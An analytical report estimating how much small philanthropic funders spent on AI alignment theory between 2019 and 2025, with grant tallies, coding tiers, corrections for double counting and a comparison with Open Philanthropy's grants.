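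The 2023 row covers theory projects that Manifund or the grantees have described in print. The Timaeus figure comes from Manifund's *What makes a good "regrant"?*, which reports that four regrantors gave $143,200 to get the group started. Hudson's $30,000 is an estimate based on what the Long-Term Future Fund usually paid for a few months of a theorist's time.

That row could be too low, but only by a limited amount. Manifund reported $1.57 million for 27 technical AI safety projects in 2023. The three theory projects and five clearly experimental or training projects received about $1.16 million of it. The largest of those five received $400,000 from one regrantor for language model research supervised by Ethan Perez. The other 19 projects received about $0.41 million. If theory's share of that money was the same as its share of the $1.16 million, it would add about $65,000 to the middle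 count.

The theory estimates for 2024 and early 2025 come from subtracting the other two cycles from the $5.1 million total and multiplying the remaining $1.2 million by those cycles' average theory shares. The core estimate of $12,000 is especially uncertain because a single grant to a theorist could exceed it.

One candidate is Abram Demski's "Understanding Trust". According to MATS's *Abram Demski*, the research uses logical induction, a mathematical model of how a reasoner with limited computing power can form and improve beliefs. One such reasoner represents human progress in science and philosophy, another represents progress in AI, and Demski asks when the first should trust the second. This is core theory by any reading. Demski had funding for it through Manifund in 2025, but it is not among the 146 regrants in the 2025 cycle, so the money must have come from a regrant before April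 or from other donors. If it was an earlier regrant, the narrow count is too low by that amount.

Some of the 2025 codes depend on judgement:

- "Synthesizing Standalone World-Models" names something to be built, a model of the world with no agent attached, so it is theory-led. If the work was mostly conceptual, the narrow count would almost double, from $42,000 to $82,000.
- "Virtue-Ethical Rationality and Training Dynamics" pairs a philosophical theory with the behaviour of models in training, and gets the same code.
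- The Groundless residency is adjacent because a residency usually mixes research with study, and its title does not tie it to one theory.
- "Systems that 'give a damn'", which received $12,000, is outside the count. The title suggests philosophy of mind at least as much as alignment.

This report codes PIBBSS as adjacent throughout, and a regrantor's explanation of an earlier grant supports that code. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, the regrantor praised three people's work. Martín Soto's work on decision theory would be core on its own. Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics to study trained models would be theory-led. Gabriel Weil's work on making AI companies liable for harm under tort law would fall outside the count. The regrantor also thought PIBBSS needed a wider range of donors, because the main funders of technical safety had moved towards applied research.

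### Dependence on a few regrantors

By the middle count, theory received about 10 per cent of Manifund's regrants, not far below its 13 per cent share in the coded Long-Term Future Fund batches. But core theory received only about 1 per cent, compared with 6 per cent in those batches.

Manifund's regranting process probably explains some of this. Manifund encourages regrantors to make "local" grants, to people they already know or can assess better than a large funder could. Most of the regrantors it announced for 2025 worked at AI companies, evaluation groups or policy organisations, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and people in these jobs meet more experimental researchers than theorists. Manifund also suggests grants of $5,000 to $50,000, which would rarely cover a theorist's salary for a year.

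Most of the theory money came from two people. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, supplied most of the 2023 total through the grants to Timaeus and Hudson. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project supplied $70,000 of the $120,000 in theory-led regrants between April and December 2025. Without these two regrantors, the middle count might have been less than half as large.

Larsen's comments on the acausal project show how much a grant can depend on one person's judgement. Larsen thought it fairly likely that the team would make no progress, and was unsure that progress would be beneficial, but trusted the researchers and had heard good things about them. Larsen noted that Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, did not fund this type of work. In January 2026, after fewer people had donated than expected, Larsen gave the project the last $10,000 of that budget,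 an amount that reflected the money left as much as the needs of the research.

### What the money bought

"Acausal research and interventions" received $80,000 from three regrantors, the most of any project with a theoretical title in the 2025 cycle. It concerns agents that cannot affect each other but can each reason about how the other will decide.

Suppose two copies of an AI system must separately choose whether to cooperate, and each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Under causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its choice will cause, so both copies defect and do badly. Under evidential decision theory, an agent also considers what its choice is evidence of. Because the copies reason identically, one copy's decision to cooperate is strong evidence that the other will too, so both cooperate and do better.

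In the Manifund proposal *Acausal safety fund a team to do research and interventions*, Chi Nguyen, Caspar Oesterheld and Emery Cooper planned to influence how AI systems handle such cases. They wanted to work out mathematically which decision theory would emerge in agents trained to cooperate with similar agents. They also planned to train language models by having them play games against copies of themselves, then check whether this had changed the models' stated views on decision theory. The project is theory-led because the experiments would be pointless without the theory.

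The team's later progress report described different work. The researchers had built a dataset to measure how well language models reason about questions with no agreed answer, such as those in philosophy, and were using it to develop a model that could criticise arguments. They had also drafted 10 to 15 blog posts explaining acausal research. The dataset would be useful to people with no interest in decision theory, so a coder relying on this report would classify the project as adjacent at most. That would cut the middle count for April to December 2025 from $120,000 to $50,000.

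The project stays in the theory-led tier because the convention is to classify by stated purpose. The progress report is also weak evidence of what the regrants paid for, because the team had not yet withdrawn any of the money. It planned to spend most of it on Cooper's salary.

A theoretical project can spend its money on things other than new theorems. In *Understanding Trust project update*, Demski reported using the 2025 funding partly to lead four people through a project at AI Safety Camp, a training programme. Two of them became co-authors of a paper that Demski had drafted in 2024. Demski also recorded most of the meetings to publish videos explaining the research, but admitted to being bad at that part.

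A regrant can also be made well before the money is paid out. The transaction log on Nguyen's page, *Chi Nguyen*, shows a single withdrawal of $80,050 (the regrants plus a $50 gift) in mid-2026, about five months after the progress report. A tally by withdrawal date would leave all of that money out of the 2019 to 2025 total. Such delays were also common in Manifund's first year. By the end of 2023, donors and investors had sent $2.06 million to projects, but users had withdrawn only $1.62 million. The tally uses the regrant date because that is when the regrantor committed the money.

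## Estimates by others and the recipients' own accounts

Nobody seems to have published a total for what small funders spent on alignment theory. The closest estimates either add up all AI safety funding or list the funding for individual research agendas. Recipients' own accounts offer a partial check, but many people who received core grants don't publish any.

### AI safety as a whole

An overview last updated in January 2025 adds up grants from the databases of Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and others. It excludes Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid double counting. By this method, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given about $53 million to AI safety since 2019. The core theory spending counted earlier would be 2 or 3 per cent of that, depending on whether the $53 million includes 2024.

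The overview has no category for theory, and some of its figures look out of date or wrong. It lists the Long-Term Future Fund's lifetime giving as about $20 million, but the total by the end of 2024 was probably about $33 million. It also lists the 2023 award to the Alignment Research Center's evaluations team as $325,000, a tenth of the amount on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own list. That could be an error in the text that did not affect the totals.

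The most useful entry for theory comes from the FTX Future Fund, which was financed by a cryptocurrency exchange and is not one of the four funders. In 2022 it listed $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for "alignment theory research", nearly half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for core theory in seven years. The exchange went bankrupt that November and some grantees had to return money, so Levine may not have received or kept the full amount.

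### Trace

Manifund's database, Trace, covers $2.8 billion in AI safety funding since 2003, across more than 4,500 grants to more than 1,800 recipients, according to its launch post, *Announcing Trace*. Where a funder publishes no figures, Manifund adds a rough guess and marks it as an estimate.

Trace sorts grants by cause area, but neither the launch post nor the list of sources mentions a category for theory. Manifund warns that AI does most of the tagging and that the tags may be inaccurate. Grants labelled only "General support" would be hard to classify even with better tagging.

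Anyone can download Trace's data and apply the four codes to a funder's rows by hand. Because Trace draws on the same records as the tallies for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Manifund, the results should come close to those tallies but wouldn't be an independent check on them.

Trace may be missing Lightspeed's awards. Its list of sources has no separate entry for Lightspeed, so it includes those awards only if they came in with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's data. If Manifund copied only that fund's main list, Trace would be missing about $1.07 million of Lightspeed's awards for core theory.

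Trace lists Jaan Tallinn's donations as a separate source, so it may include some of the roughly $12 million of his 2024 grants that are missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list.

### Money by research agenda

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a catalogue of active research agendas, comes closest to a tally of spending on theory. For each agenda, the reviewers estimated the number of staff and looked for publicly announced funding in 2023 and 2024. They spent about an hour on each entry and said the funding was hard to establish.

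The theory section has 14 agendas with a line for funding, and only six of those lines contain an amount. The reviewers give no total, but the six amounts add up to at least $3.8 million from funders of all sizes. The Alignment Research Center and the Center on Long-Term Risk account for nearly four-fifths of that sum.

Many of the review's amounts exactly match entries on the funders' lists, which suggests the reviewers took them from there. The table includes Simplex and Timaeus, which the review places outside its theory section.

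| Agenda or group | Review's figure | Likely origin | What other records show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanessa Kosoy's learning theory | $123,000 | $100,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund and $23,000 for ALTER | A further $316,900 for ALTER from Lightspeed |
| Orthogonal | $55,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund's main list | $713,000 due in total |
| Simplex | $74,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2024 | Possibly an earlier Lightspeed award |
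| Center on Long-Term Risk | $1,327,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023 | Two other funders, amounts not given |
| Timaeus | $700,050 | Unclear | At least $941,200 from Manifund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund |

The reviewers apparently used the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main list without Lightspeed's first payments, so the review has the same gaps as that list. The row for Kosoy's research depends on ALTER having passed its money to that research, which is a guess based on the matching amounts.

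The Center on Long-Term Risk's income was clearly higher than the $1,327,000 figure. The reviewers put its staff at 10 or more. Over two years, that sum would pay ten people about $66,000 each a year, with nothing left for rent, computing or travel. The reviewers name Polaris Ventures and Community Foundation Ireland as other funders, so presumably they paid much of the rest.

Alex Altair's group is a smaller case that helps with a gap in the Long-Term Future Fund's records. The review lists $60,000 in funding for the group, all from that fund, but the fund's table for early 2023 shows only $19,000 for Altair and his colleague Alfred Harwood. The other $41,000 or so probably came between May 2023 and the end of 2024, a period for which the count uses average shares instead of individual grants. This suggests that the fund kept paying for core theory after it raised its standards, though one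 group isn't enough to estimate how much.

The staffing estimates allow a rough check that doesn't rely on grant lists. Three of the 14 agendas are best left out: shard theory, which the reviewers describe as mainly empirical by then, and two large entries that cover a lot besides theory. The other 11 together had between 14 and 86 full-time researchers, who would have cost $1.4 million to $8.6 million a year at an assumed $100,000 each.

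Small funders probably gave about $0.8 million for core theory in 2024, which is below the bottom of that range. Some theorists may still have been living on the larger awards of 2023, and others had different sources of money. For example, Google DeepMind supported work on causal models of agents, and Kosoy had funding from ARIA, a British government research agency. The range is too wide to use for correcting the count, but it makes it unlikely that small funders paid for most of the field.

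*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) has a table of 323 events, including individual grants, sorted by research direction, one of which is agent foundations. The grants total about $764 million, but the coverage is uneven. It puts interpretability grants at roughly $1 million, although Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI $2.6 million for interpretability research in a single grant in 2023. A total for agent foundations from the same table could be just as incomplete.

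The genealogy also describes agent foundations as fading after 2021, with only one later event, MIRI's turn to policy in 2024. Yet the Survival and Flourishing Fund made more than half of its core theory recommendations in 2025. Both can be true, because the table of events records institutions opening, closing and changing direction, not individual researchers such as Sam Eisenstat or James Payor receiving a year's funding.

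### What a group's own accounts can show

A recipient's accounts cover money from every donor and may also show how the group spent it, while a funder's list shows only what one donor meant to give. American charities above a certain size file an annual tax return, Form 990, which lists their total income, wages and expenses, describes their largest programmes and usually gives the cost of each. The public copy normally leaves out donors' names, so a reader can see that a charity had other money but not where it came from.

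The Alignment Research Center's filings are the best example, because they show the most theoretical research the Survival and Flourishing Fund could have paid for there. The fund recommended $2,179,000 for the center in 2022, and the center spent $1,425,170 in total that year. If 54 per cent of that spending went to theory, the highest of the earlier estimates, the center spent about $770,000 on it. The center reported spending another $938,180 on theoretical research in 2023, which brings the total for the two years to about $1.71 million.

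So even if the fund's award had paid for all of the center's theory work in 2022 and 2023, about $470,000 would have been left over. Coding the whole award as core theory therefore overstates the fund's spending on theory, unless the center saved much of the award for later years. The fund probably covered well under the full cost of that work, since Open Philanthropy was also supporting the center.

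For 2023 and 2024, the shallow review lists $1.7 million in announced funding for the center's theory team and names the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as the funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended only $197,000 for the team in those years, so about $1.5 million presumably came from the Future of Life Institute. At the 2023 rate of spending, $1.7 million would have covered the team for nearly 22 months. The announced funding and the reported spending are at least consistent with each other, which can't be established from most groups' records.

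A count of small funders can miss large gifts like the two MIRI received in 2021, about $15.6 million from an anonymous cryptocurrency donor and $4 million from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin. Together, these gifts roughly equal the broad count for the Survival and Flourishing Fund over all seven years. They may help explain why that fund recommended nothing for MIRI from 2021 to 2023.

Most of that money can't safely be included in a total for theory, because MIRI changed direction more than once. A gift with no stated purpose could have paid for any of MIRI's work or stayed in reserve, and a tax return with a single figure for research would not show how much went to agent foundations.

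Tax returns are better at showing what kind of work a group does. According to the funding overview, MIRI's total expenses were 1.6 times its wages, compared with 3.3 times at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on language models. Wages were therefore about 62 per cent of spending at MIRI and 30 per cent at Redwood. Computing costs probably explain much of the difference. This ratio could help to classify a group with an uninformative name, although a policy institute's ratio would be similar to a theory group's.

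### Timaeus in 2023

Timaeus is a good test of whether two sets of records agree, because it started in 2023 and had few donors. When it first applied through Manifund, it had no other funding but had also applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund's regrantors gave it $143,200, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund lists another $455,000, for a total of $598,200.

Manifund (2026) puts the amount Timaeus raised that year at $599,700, which is $1,500, or 0.25 per cent, more. Rounding and small gifts from individuals could easily account for the difference. Manifund lists what regrantors gave a project separately from the total it raised, and the two can differ widely. Lightcone Infrastructure, for instance, raised $238,000, of which regrantors gave $135,000.

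This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Manifund keeps records of its own regrants, and its article cites the $455,000 award, so its total almost certainly comes from the same two sources. If the Survival and Flourishing Fund had paid only $400,000, both totals would be $55,000 too high and would still agree.

Manifund also used the number to estimate what early donors would have earned if Timaeus had been a startup, treating its later merger into a larger organisation, Resolution, as the payoff. The result was 53 times their money, which supported Manifund's case for regranting. Manifund needed only a rough total for this, not one checked against bank records.

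The recipient's own figure is more independent and slightly different. In October 2023, *Announcing Timaeus* reported the Manifund grant as $142,000. A last donation may have arrived later, or somebody may have rounded down. The announcement confirms that the researchers knew of a grant of about that size. It can't confirm the Survival and Flourishing Fund's award, because that came later in the autumn.

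The shallow review names EA Funds as a third funder of Timaeus, but the $599,700 leaves no room for a grant of any size from it in 2023. The money may have come in 2024 or gone to one of the researchers personally. Ashgro, the fiscal sponsor that received money on Timaeus's behalf, has the records that could settle this. They would show how much arrived, when, and how much Ashgro kept as its fee.

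Recipients sometimes report funding they requested but did not receive, which funders' lists leave out. According to Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), the group asked for $670,000 for four later projects and received $80,680. It never built its proposed tool for detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input), and it dropped a project on jailbreaking. Work on how a preference for simple solutions might lead to deceptive systems became a position paper. Some ideas from the fourth project went into a paper funded by the UK AI Security Institute.

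The $80,680 is also relevant to the weakest part of the Manifund tally, the estimate of $107,000 in theory-led regrants for 2024 and early 2025. Any regrants in the $80,680 probably date from that period, because Timaeus is missing from the list of regrants that starts in April 2025. If regrantors gave most of the $80,680, this one project would account for most of the estimate, and the real total could well be higher.

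### Theorists without accounts

Recipients' accounts are least helpful for theorists living on personal grants, who matter most to the narrow count, because individuals don't file a charity's tax return. The charity that made the grant does file one, but Form 990 generally groups grants to individuals by type, with the number of recipients and a combined amount. A reader might learn that a charity supported 80 researchers but not whether any of them worked on agent foundations.

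Grants are also hard to identify when a fiscal sponsor runs a project as part of its own organisation, because the sponsor's accounts record the grant as its own income and include the theorist's pay in its total wage bill. Lightcone Infrastructure's accounts include John Wentworth's and David Lorell's awards in this way, and Ashgro's include those of CORAL and AFFINE.

These four recipients were due $872,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025, slightly more than half of its core theory recommendations that year. Someone totaling tax returns would easily find MIRI and the Alignment Research Center but could miss all of this money. The Long-Term Future Fund's core grants would be even harder to find, since nearly all of them went to individuals. For most of these people, the only account of how they spent the money is a progress report, if they wrote one.

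## Combining the records: double counting, unpublished grants and the range of totals

The four funders' records show a combined total of about $6.7 million for core theory from 2019 to 2025, after correcting for double counting and unpublished grants. Adding theory-led work raises the total to $11.9 million, and adding adjacent work as well raises it to $28.2 million.

### The sum

The calculation for each count is:

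*T* = *S* + *L* + *F* + *M* − *D* + *U*

*S* is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, *L* is Lightspeed's awards, *F* is the estimate for the Long-Term Future Fund and *M* is Manifund's regrants. *D* is money that appears on two lists. *U* is money missing from the lists, and it has two rows in the table, one for the part that is known and one for the part that is a guess. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

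| Step | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (*S*) | 3,225 | 5,404 | 19,698 |
| Lightspeed Grants (*L*) | 1,129 | 1,367 | 1,938 |
| Long-Term Future Fund (*F*) | 2,000 | 4,300 | 5,600 |
| Manifund (*M*) | 42 | 423 | 482 |
| Sum of the four tallies | 6,396 | 11,494 | 27,718 |
| Lightspeed money also on the main list (*D*) | −55 | −84 | −153 |
| Speculation grants above the final award (*U*, known) | +228 | +228 | +294 |
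| Allowance for unpublished grants (*U*, estimated) | +130 | +280 | +370 |
| **Total (*T*)** | **6,699** | **11,918** | **28,229** |

Individual grants that a reader can look up and recode make up about 79 per cent of the narrow total, 73 per cent of the middle total and 85 per cent of the broad total. The rest is much less certain because it comes from applying average shares to grants that nobody has coded, most of them made by the Long-Term Future Fund.

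The allowance covers the Long-Term Future Fund's private grants. In the sixteen months to April 2023, grantees who asked for no public report received 11.6 per cent of the fund's payments. The estimate for the whole period starts from the fund's lifetime total of just under $35 million, which may or may not include such grants. If it excludes them, and their share of payments was always about the same, roughly $4.3 million is missing. Based on the average share of the fund's spending that falls within each count, that would add $270,000 to the narrow count, $560,000 to the middle and $740,000 to the broad. The table adds half of each amount, since there is no good reason to assume that the total includes the private grants or that it excludes them.

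The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figures need no allowance for unpublished grants, at least for its recent rounds. The recommendations listed for 2024 add up to $19.01 million, exactly the total it announced, although the fund warns that its announcements list only "most" of its recommendations.

### Transfers between the funders

Counting the same grant twice always inflates the total. A gift from one funder to another inflates it only if someone codes both the gift and the grants made from it as theory.

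Suppose the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends $100,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund, which gives $6,000 of it to a mathematician and spends the rest on policy and biosecurity. The correct total for theory is $6,000, which a coder gets by excluding the $100,000 and counting the mathematician's grant. A coder who treats the Long-Term Future Fund as an adjacent recipient counts both and gets $106,000, which is $100,000 too high. Only $6,000 of that error is double counting, and the other $94,000 is money spent on policy and biosecurity.

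The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund of $675,000 and $1,417,000 in 2021 and $692,000 in 2023. The 2023 figure combines $564,000 recommended through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's own process with $128,000 from Lightspeed's second tranche. The main list omits a further $69,600 from Lightspeed's first tranche. Including it brings the total to about $2.85 million.

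None of that money is in *S* or *L*, because the Long-Term Future Fund supports many kinds of work and is therefore excluded as general infrastructure. The theory grants it made with the money are counted once, in *F*. If the fund divided the $2.85 million in its average proportions, about $175,000 went to core theory and about $490,000 to theory on the broad definition. Coding the gifts as adjacent would add the full $2.85 million to the broad count, although less than a fifth of it went to theory and that part is already counted.

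The same treatment applies to some smaller transfers. In 2023 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $1,241,000 for Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company, through the charity that runs Manifund. In 2024 it recommended $90,000 for Manifund and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which shared a parent charity with the Long-Term Future Fund. Any theory grants from that $530,000 could be missing from *F*, but at the usual share they would include only about $33,000 for core theory.

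A single gift can appear in three sets of records. In 2023 donors could give to the Long-Term Future Fund through Manifund, and Open Philanthropy added two dollars for each dollar donated. In a later update to Manifund's *Long-Term Future Fund*, Linch Zhang, one of the fund's managers, reported that the fund had paid out both the donations and the match. A $100 gift would appear as $100 on Manifund, the $200 match would be part of a larger grant in Open Philanthropy's records, and the Long-Term Future Fund's database would include the combined $300 in its grants. Adding the three amounts would give $600 for $300 of research.

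### The last decision-maker or the original donor

Whether a grant counts as a small funder's spending depends on whether it is attributed to the last decision-maker, who chose the recipient, or to the original donor, who supplied the money.

Counting the Survival and Flourishing Fund's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund under the original donor would move about $175,000 of core theory funding from the Long-Term Future Fund's column to Tallinn's. The total would not change, because both are small funders.

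Open Philanthropy's money changes the total. Linch (2023), in a fundraising appeal for the Long-Term Future Fund, put Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's 2022 funding at 40 per cent, while Bergal reported 45 per cent. This difference changes the narrow count by only about $21,000.

Starting in August 2023, Open Philanthropy matched donations two for one instead of making fixed grants, up to $3.5 million for the Long-Term Future Fund. If a donor gave $1,000, Open Philanthropy added $2,000, and the fund could then give a theorist $3,000. All $3,000 counts as small-funder spending if money is assigned to the last organization that decided how to spend it, but only $1,000 does if money is assigned to its original donor, because the other $2,000 came from Open Philanthropy.

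EA Funds reported on 21 December 2023 that donors had filled the match, which took $1.75 million in donations. With the matching money, the total was $5.25 million, almost as much as the fund paid out between May 2023 and March 2024.

Open Philanthropy probably didn't match any of Tallinn's money. Its terms excluded funders who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to the wider field, and Tallinn gave well over that. Without the exclusion, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $692,000 could have brought in another $1.38 million.

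The table below first subtracts 45 per cent of the theory grants coded for 2022. It then subtracts the part of $3.5 million that would go to theory at the fund's average shares. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| By last decision-maker | 6.70 | 11.92 | 28.23 |
| Open Philanthropy's share of 2022 grants | −0.19 | −0.38 | −0.51 |
| Open Philanthropy's match | −0.21 | −0.45 | −0.60 |
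| By original donor | 6.30 | 11.09 | 27.12 |

Open Philanthropy's grant records provide a rough check on the deduction. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (2022) lists $7,783,000 over two years for the Long-Term Future Fund and its sister, the EA Infrastructure Fund. A second Good Ventures entry lists $3,150,000, including $150,000 for operating costs. Open Philanthropy lists a further $5,026,513 after May 2023, probably including the match. None of the entries gives the split between the two funds. If they shared the money equally, the Long-Term Future Fund received about $7.9 million, enough for about $490,000 of core theory, which roughly agrees with the $400,000 deducted in the table.

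The percentages for 2022 are harder to reconcile with those entries. Linch reports that the Long-Term Future Fund paid out $12 million that year, and that the Infrastructure Fund paid out $13 million and got 84 per cent of its funding from Open Philanthropy. If the shares applied to payouts, Open Philanthropy would have supplied around $16 million in 2022 alone, as much as it promised in the three entries over a longer period. The shares may instead refer to income, with the funds also spending reserves, or Open Philanthropy may have made other grants. If the funds were spending reserves, the deduction for 2022 is probably somewhat too large.

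Strict attribution by original donor would also add money that the four tallies omit, such as gifts Tallinn made without going through any of these funders. Those gifts could offset much of the deduction from the narrow count.

The totals attribute each grant to the last decision-maker, because a theorist looking for money needs to know who could approve a grant. This rule also requires fewer guesses, since published grant lists name the body that chose the recipient but rarely trace each dollar to its source. The same rule has to apply to both the small funders and Open Philanthropy, or a comparison between them will count regranted money twice or leave it out.

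### Money that the lists don't show

Five kinds of funding are missing from the public lists or listed with the wrong amount. The third column gives an estimate of how much of each kind went to core theory.

| Missing money | Known size | Core theory | In the total? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund's private grants | $1.41M in sixteen months, perhaps $4.3M over the period | About $270,000 | Half |
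| Applications referred to other funders | $731,000 in three reports | About $45,000 | No |
| Speculation grants above the final award | $3.95M from late 2023 to 2025 | $228,000 | Yes |
| Tallinn's gifts outside the fund | About $12M in 2024 | About $250,000 | No |
| Sister programme for individuals | Unknown | Unknown | No |

Private grants could add at most $1.41 million to the narrow count for the sixteen months to April 2023, even if every unreported grantee was a theorist.

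The unlisted share might be larger than 11.6 per cent. Bergal's $12.16 million for sixteen months is barely more than Linch's $12 million for 2022 alone, and somebody from EA Funds gave the 2022 figure as about $10 million in the comments on the organisation's announcement. The public table lists only $7.6 million for that year. Some of the gap must be due to timing, because a grant approved in late 2021 might be paid in 2022. But if private grants made up half of the gap between $7.6 million and $12 million, they would be nearly a fifth of the year's money.

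Bergal's *Long-Term Future Fund December 2021 grant recommendations* reports two referrals worth $110,000, in addition to the fund's four already described, worth $621,000. If all six went to core theorists, the missing money would equal 11 per cent of the narrow count, but if core theorists received only their usual share of the fund's money, it would equal less than 1 per cent.

The total excludes referred applications because another funder made the final decision, but it may still include some if that funder was the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The same report mentions three approved grants, worth $102,000, that the recipients later withdrew, so a tally of approvals would overstate the amount paid.

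**Speculation grants.** These are the best documented of the five, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund's announcements show the early grant beside the final recommendation. Anyone can therefore rebuild the published excess recipient by recipient:

- In late 2023, eight recipients were due $2.51 million more than the final recommendations. The fund's announcement includes Tallinn's separate grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in that figure. Orthogonal and Topos are the only two of the eight in the theory count.
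- In 2024, according to the fund, seven recipients were due an extra $0.85 million, none of it for groups in the theory count. More than half was for the normative theory lab at the Australian National University.
- In 2025, seven recipients were due an extra $0.59 million, according to the fund's figures. James Payor is the only one of them in the theory count.

The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had an excess in both of the last two rounds. It was due $495,000 in total, but the main list shows $345,000, so a coder who counts it as theory should use the larger figure.

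These sums account for the whole excess that the fund announced, but they cover only organisations that also received a final recommendation. A theorist who got a speculation grant but no final recommendation could be missing from both the list and the excess.

The table's $250,000 for Tallinn's other gifts is based on the assumption that core theory received 2 per cent of the roughly $12 million missing from the main list for 2024, the same share it received of the fund's recommendations. This assumption is weak because a donor acting alone could easily favour theory more than a panel does, or ignore it. Doubling the share would add another $250,000.

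Timing probably explains part of the $12 million. Tallinn reported more than $4 million of grants in the first quarter of 2025, not counting 2024 grants that were slow to pay out. Some of those first-quarter grants may have been speculation grants for the 2025 round, in which case they are already on the main list.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had a sister programme that paid individuals, and its grants are not in the fund's list of recommendations. The fund's announcements don't give a total for the programme, so they don't set an upper limit on its spending on theory. If it made ten theory grants of $27,500 each, the median for the Long-Term Future Fund's core grants, including them would raise the narrow count by 4 per cent. The missing grants matter most for the early years, when the main list shows hardly any money for individual theorists.

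### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes only one assumption. The rows are in descending order of their largest effect on any of the three counts. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Change | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the next tier | +5.2 | +16.3 | n/a |
| Code Mila and David Krueger's group as adjacent | 0 | 0 | +5.0 |
| All matching pledges lapse | 0 | −0.3 | −3.2 |
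| Lowest or highest theory share for the Long-Term Future Fund | −0.1 or +0.7 | −1.1 or +1.8 | −1.9 or +2.6 |
| Leave out Topos | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |
| Code the Alignment Research Center's 2022 award as core | +2.2 | +2.2 | 0 |
| A tenth of other recommendations never paid | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.9 |
| Attribute grants to the original donor | −0.4 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| No unpublished grants, or twice the usual theory share among them | −0.1 or +0.4 | −0.3 or +0.8 | −0.4 or +1.1 |
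| Code Andrew Critch's award as adjacent | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |
| Code MIRI's 2020 awards as core | +0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The definition of theory has by far the largest effect on the total. In the narrow count, the next largest effect comes from the Alignment Research Center's award, which makes up almost a third of the total. Unpublished grants matter much less, and matching pledges have no effect because no core theorist received one. The broad count includes the award either way, but accounting for matching pledges could lower that total by 11 per cent.

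Unpublished grants are a small source of error. Even if the theory share among the Long-Term Future Fund's private grants were doubled, and the fund's lifetime total omitted all of them, the narrow count would rise by only 6 per cent. Finding out how the Alignment Research Center spent its 2022 award would improve the estimate more than identifying the private grantees.

The row for unpaid recommendations applies only to the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed, and it leaves out matching pledges. The rate of one tenth is a guess based on the Long-Term Future Fund's shortfalls. The true rate may be lower for core theory in 2025, because speculation grants had already covered part of that money.

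### The range for each count

A range should reflect mistakes in the estimate, so it leaves out the choice of tier and the choice of attribution rule, which are decisions about what to measure. The other nine rows could each be wrong, but they are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction. If they are independent, the standard way to combine them is to square the effects, add the squares and take the square root. For the narrow count, four of them push upwards:

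√(2.2² + 0.9² + 0.7² + 0.4²) ≈ 2.5

That puts the top of the narrow range at $9.2 million. The same calculation for the downward effects gives about 1.0, so the bottom is $5.7 million.

| Count | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $5.7M | $6.7M | $9.2M |
| Middle | $10.3M | $11.9M | $14.9M |
| Broad | $23.3M | $28.2M | $34.0M |

These ranges rest partly on judgement, so they are not statistical confidence intervals. The errors are also not fully independent, because a coder who is generous about one organisation will probably be generous about others. If every doubtful assumption went the same way, the narrow count could be as low as $5.1 million or as high as $10.9 million.

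The narrow range extends further above its central figure than below it because the coding rule puts doubtful grants in the tier further from core. The broad central figure is more likely than the narrow one to be too high because it counts every matching pledge as paid.

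## Comparison with Open Philanthropy's spending on theory

Under the same coding rule, Open Philanthropy gave $1.65 million for core theory from 2019 to 2025, about a quarter of the small funders' $6.7 million. With theory-led work included, Open Philanthropy gave $13.6 million and the small funders gave $11.9 million. The broad totals are almost equal, at $29.0 million for Open Philanthropy and $28.2 million for the small funders.

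### The grants

| Recipient | Awarded | Amount | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Theory-led |
| MIRI | February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Theory-led |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | January 2021 | $11,355,246 | Adjacent |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI (collaboration grant) | February 2022 | $1,126,160 | Adjacent |
| Alignment Research Center | March 2022 | $265,000 | Adjacent |
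| Alignment Research Center | November 2022 | $1,250,000 | Adjacent |
| Center for AI Safety (philosophy fellowship) | Probably early 2023 | $1,433,000 | Adjacent |
| Timaeus | January 2025 | $1,557,000 | Theory-led |
| University of Texas at Austin | May 2025 | $1,650,000 | Core |

The two grants to MIRI make up most of the middle count. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* lists the first as $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. The second also covered two years, and MIRI (2020) expected it and the remainder of the first to provide $4.38 million a year, about 60 per cent of its budget. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, so the $883,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in 2020 would have covered about six weeks of it.

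Open Philanthropy's database lists the second grant as $7,703,750, but Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists $6,243,750. The $1.46 million difference came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX, who gave through a partnership with Open Philanthropy. The tally uses the larger figure because it assigns each grant to the last organisation that chose the recipient.

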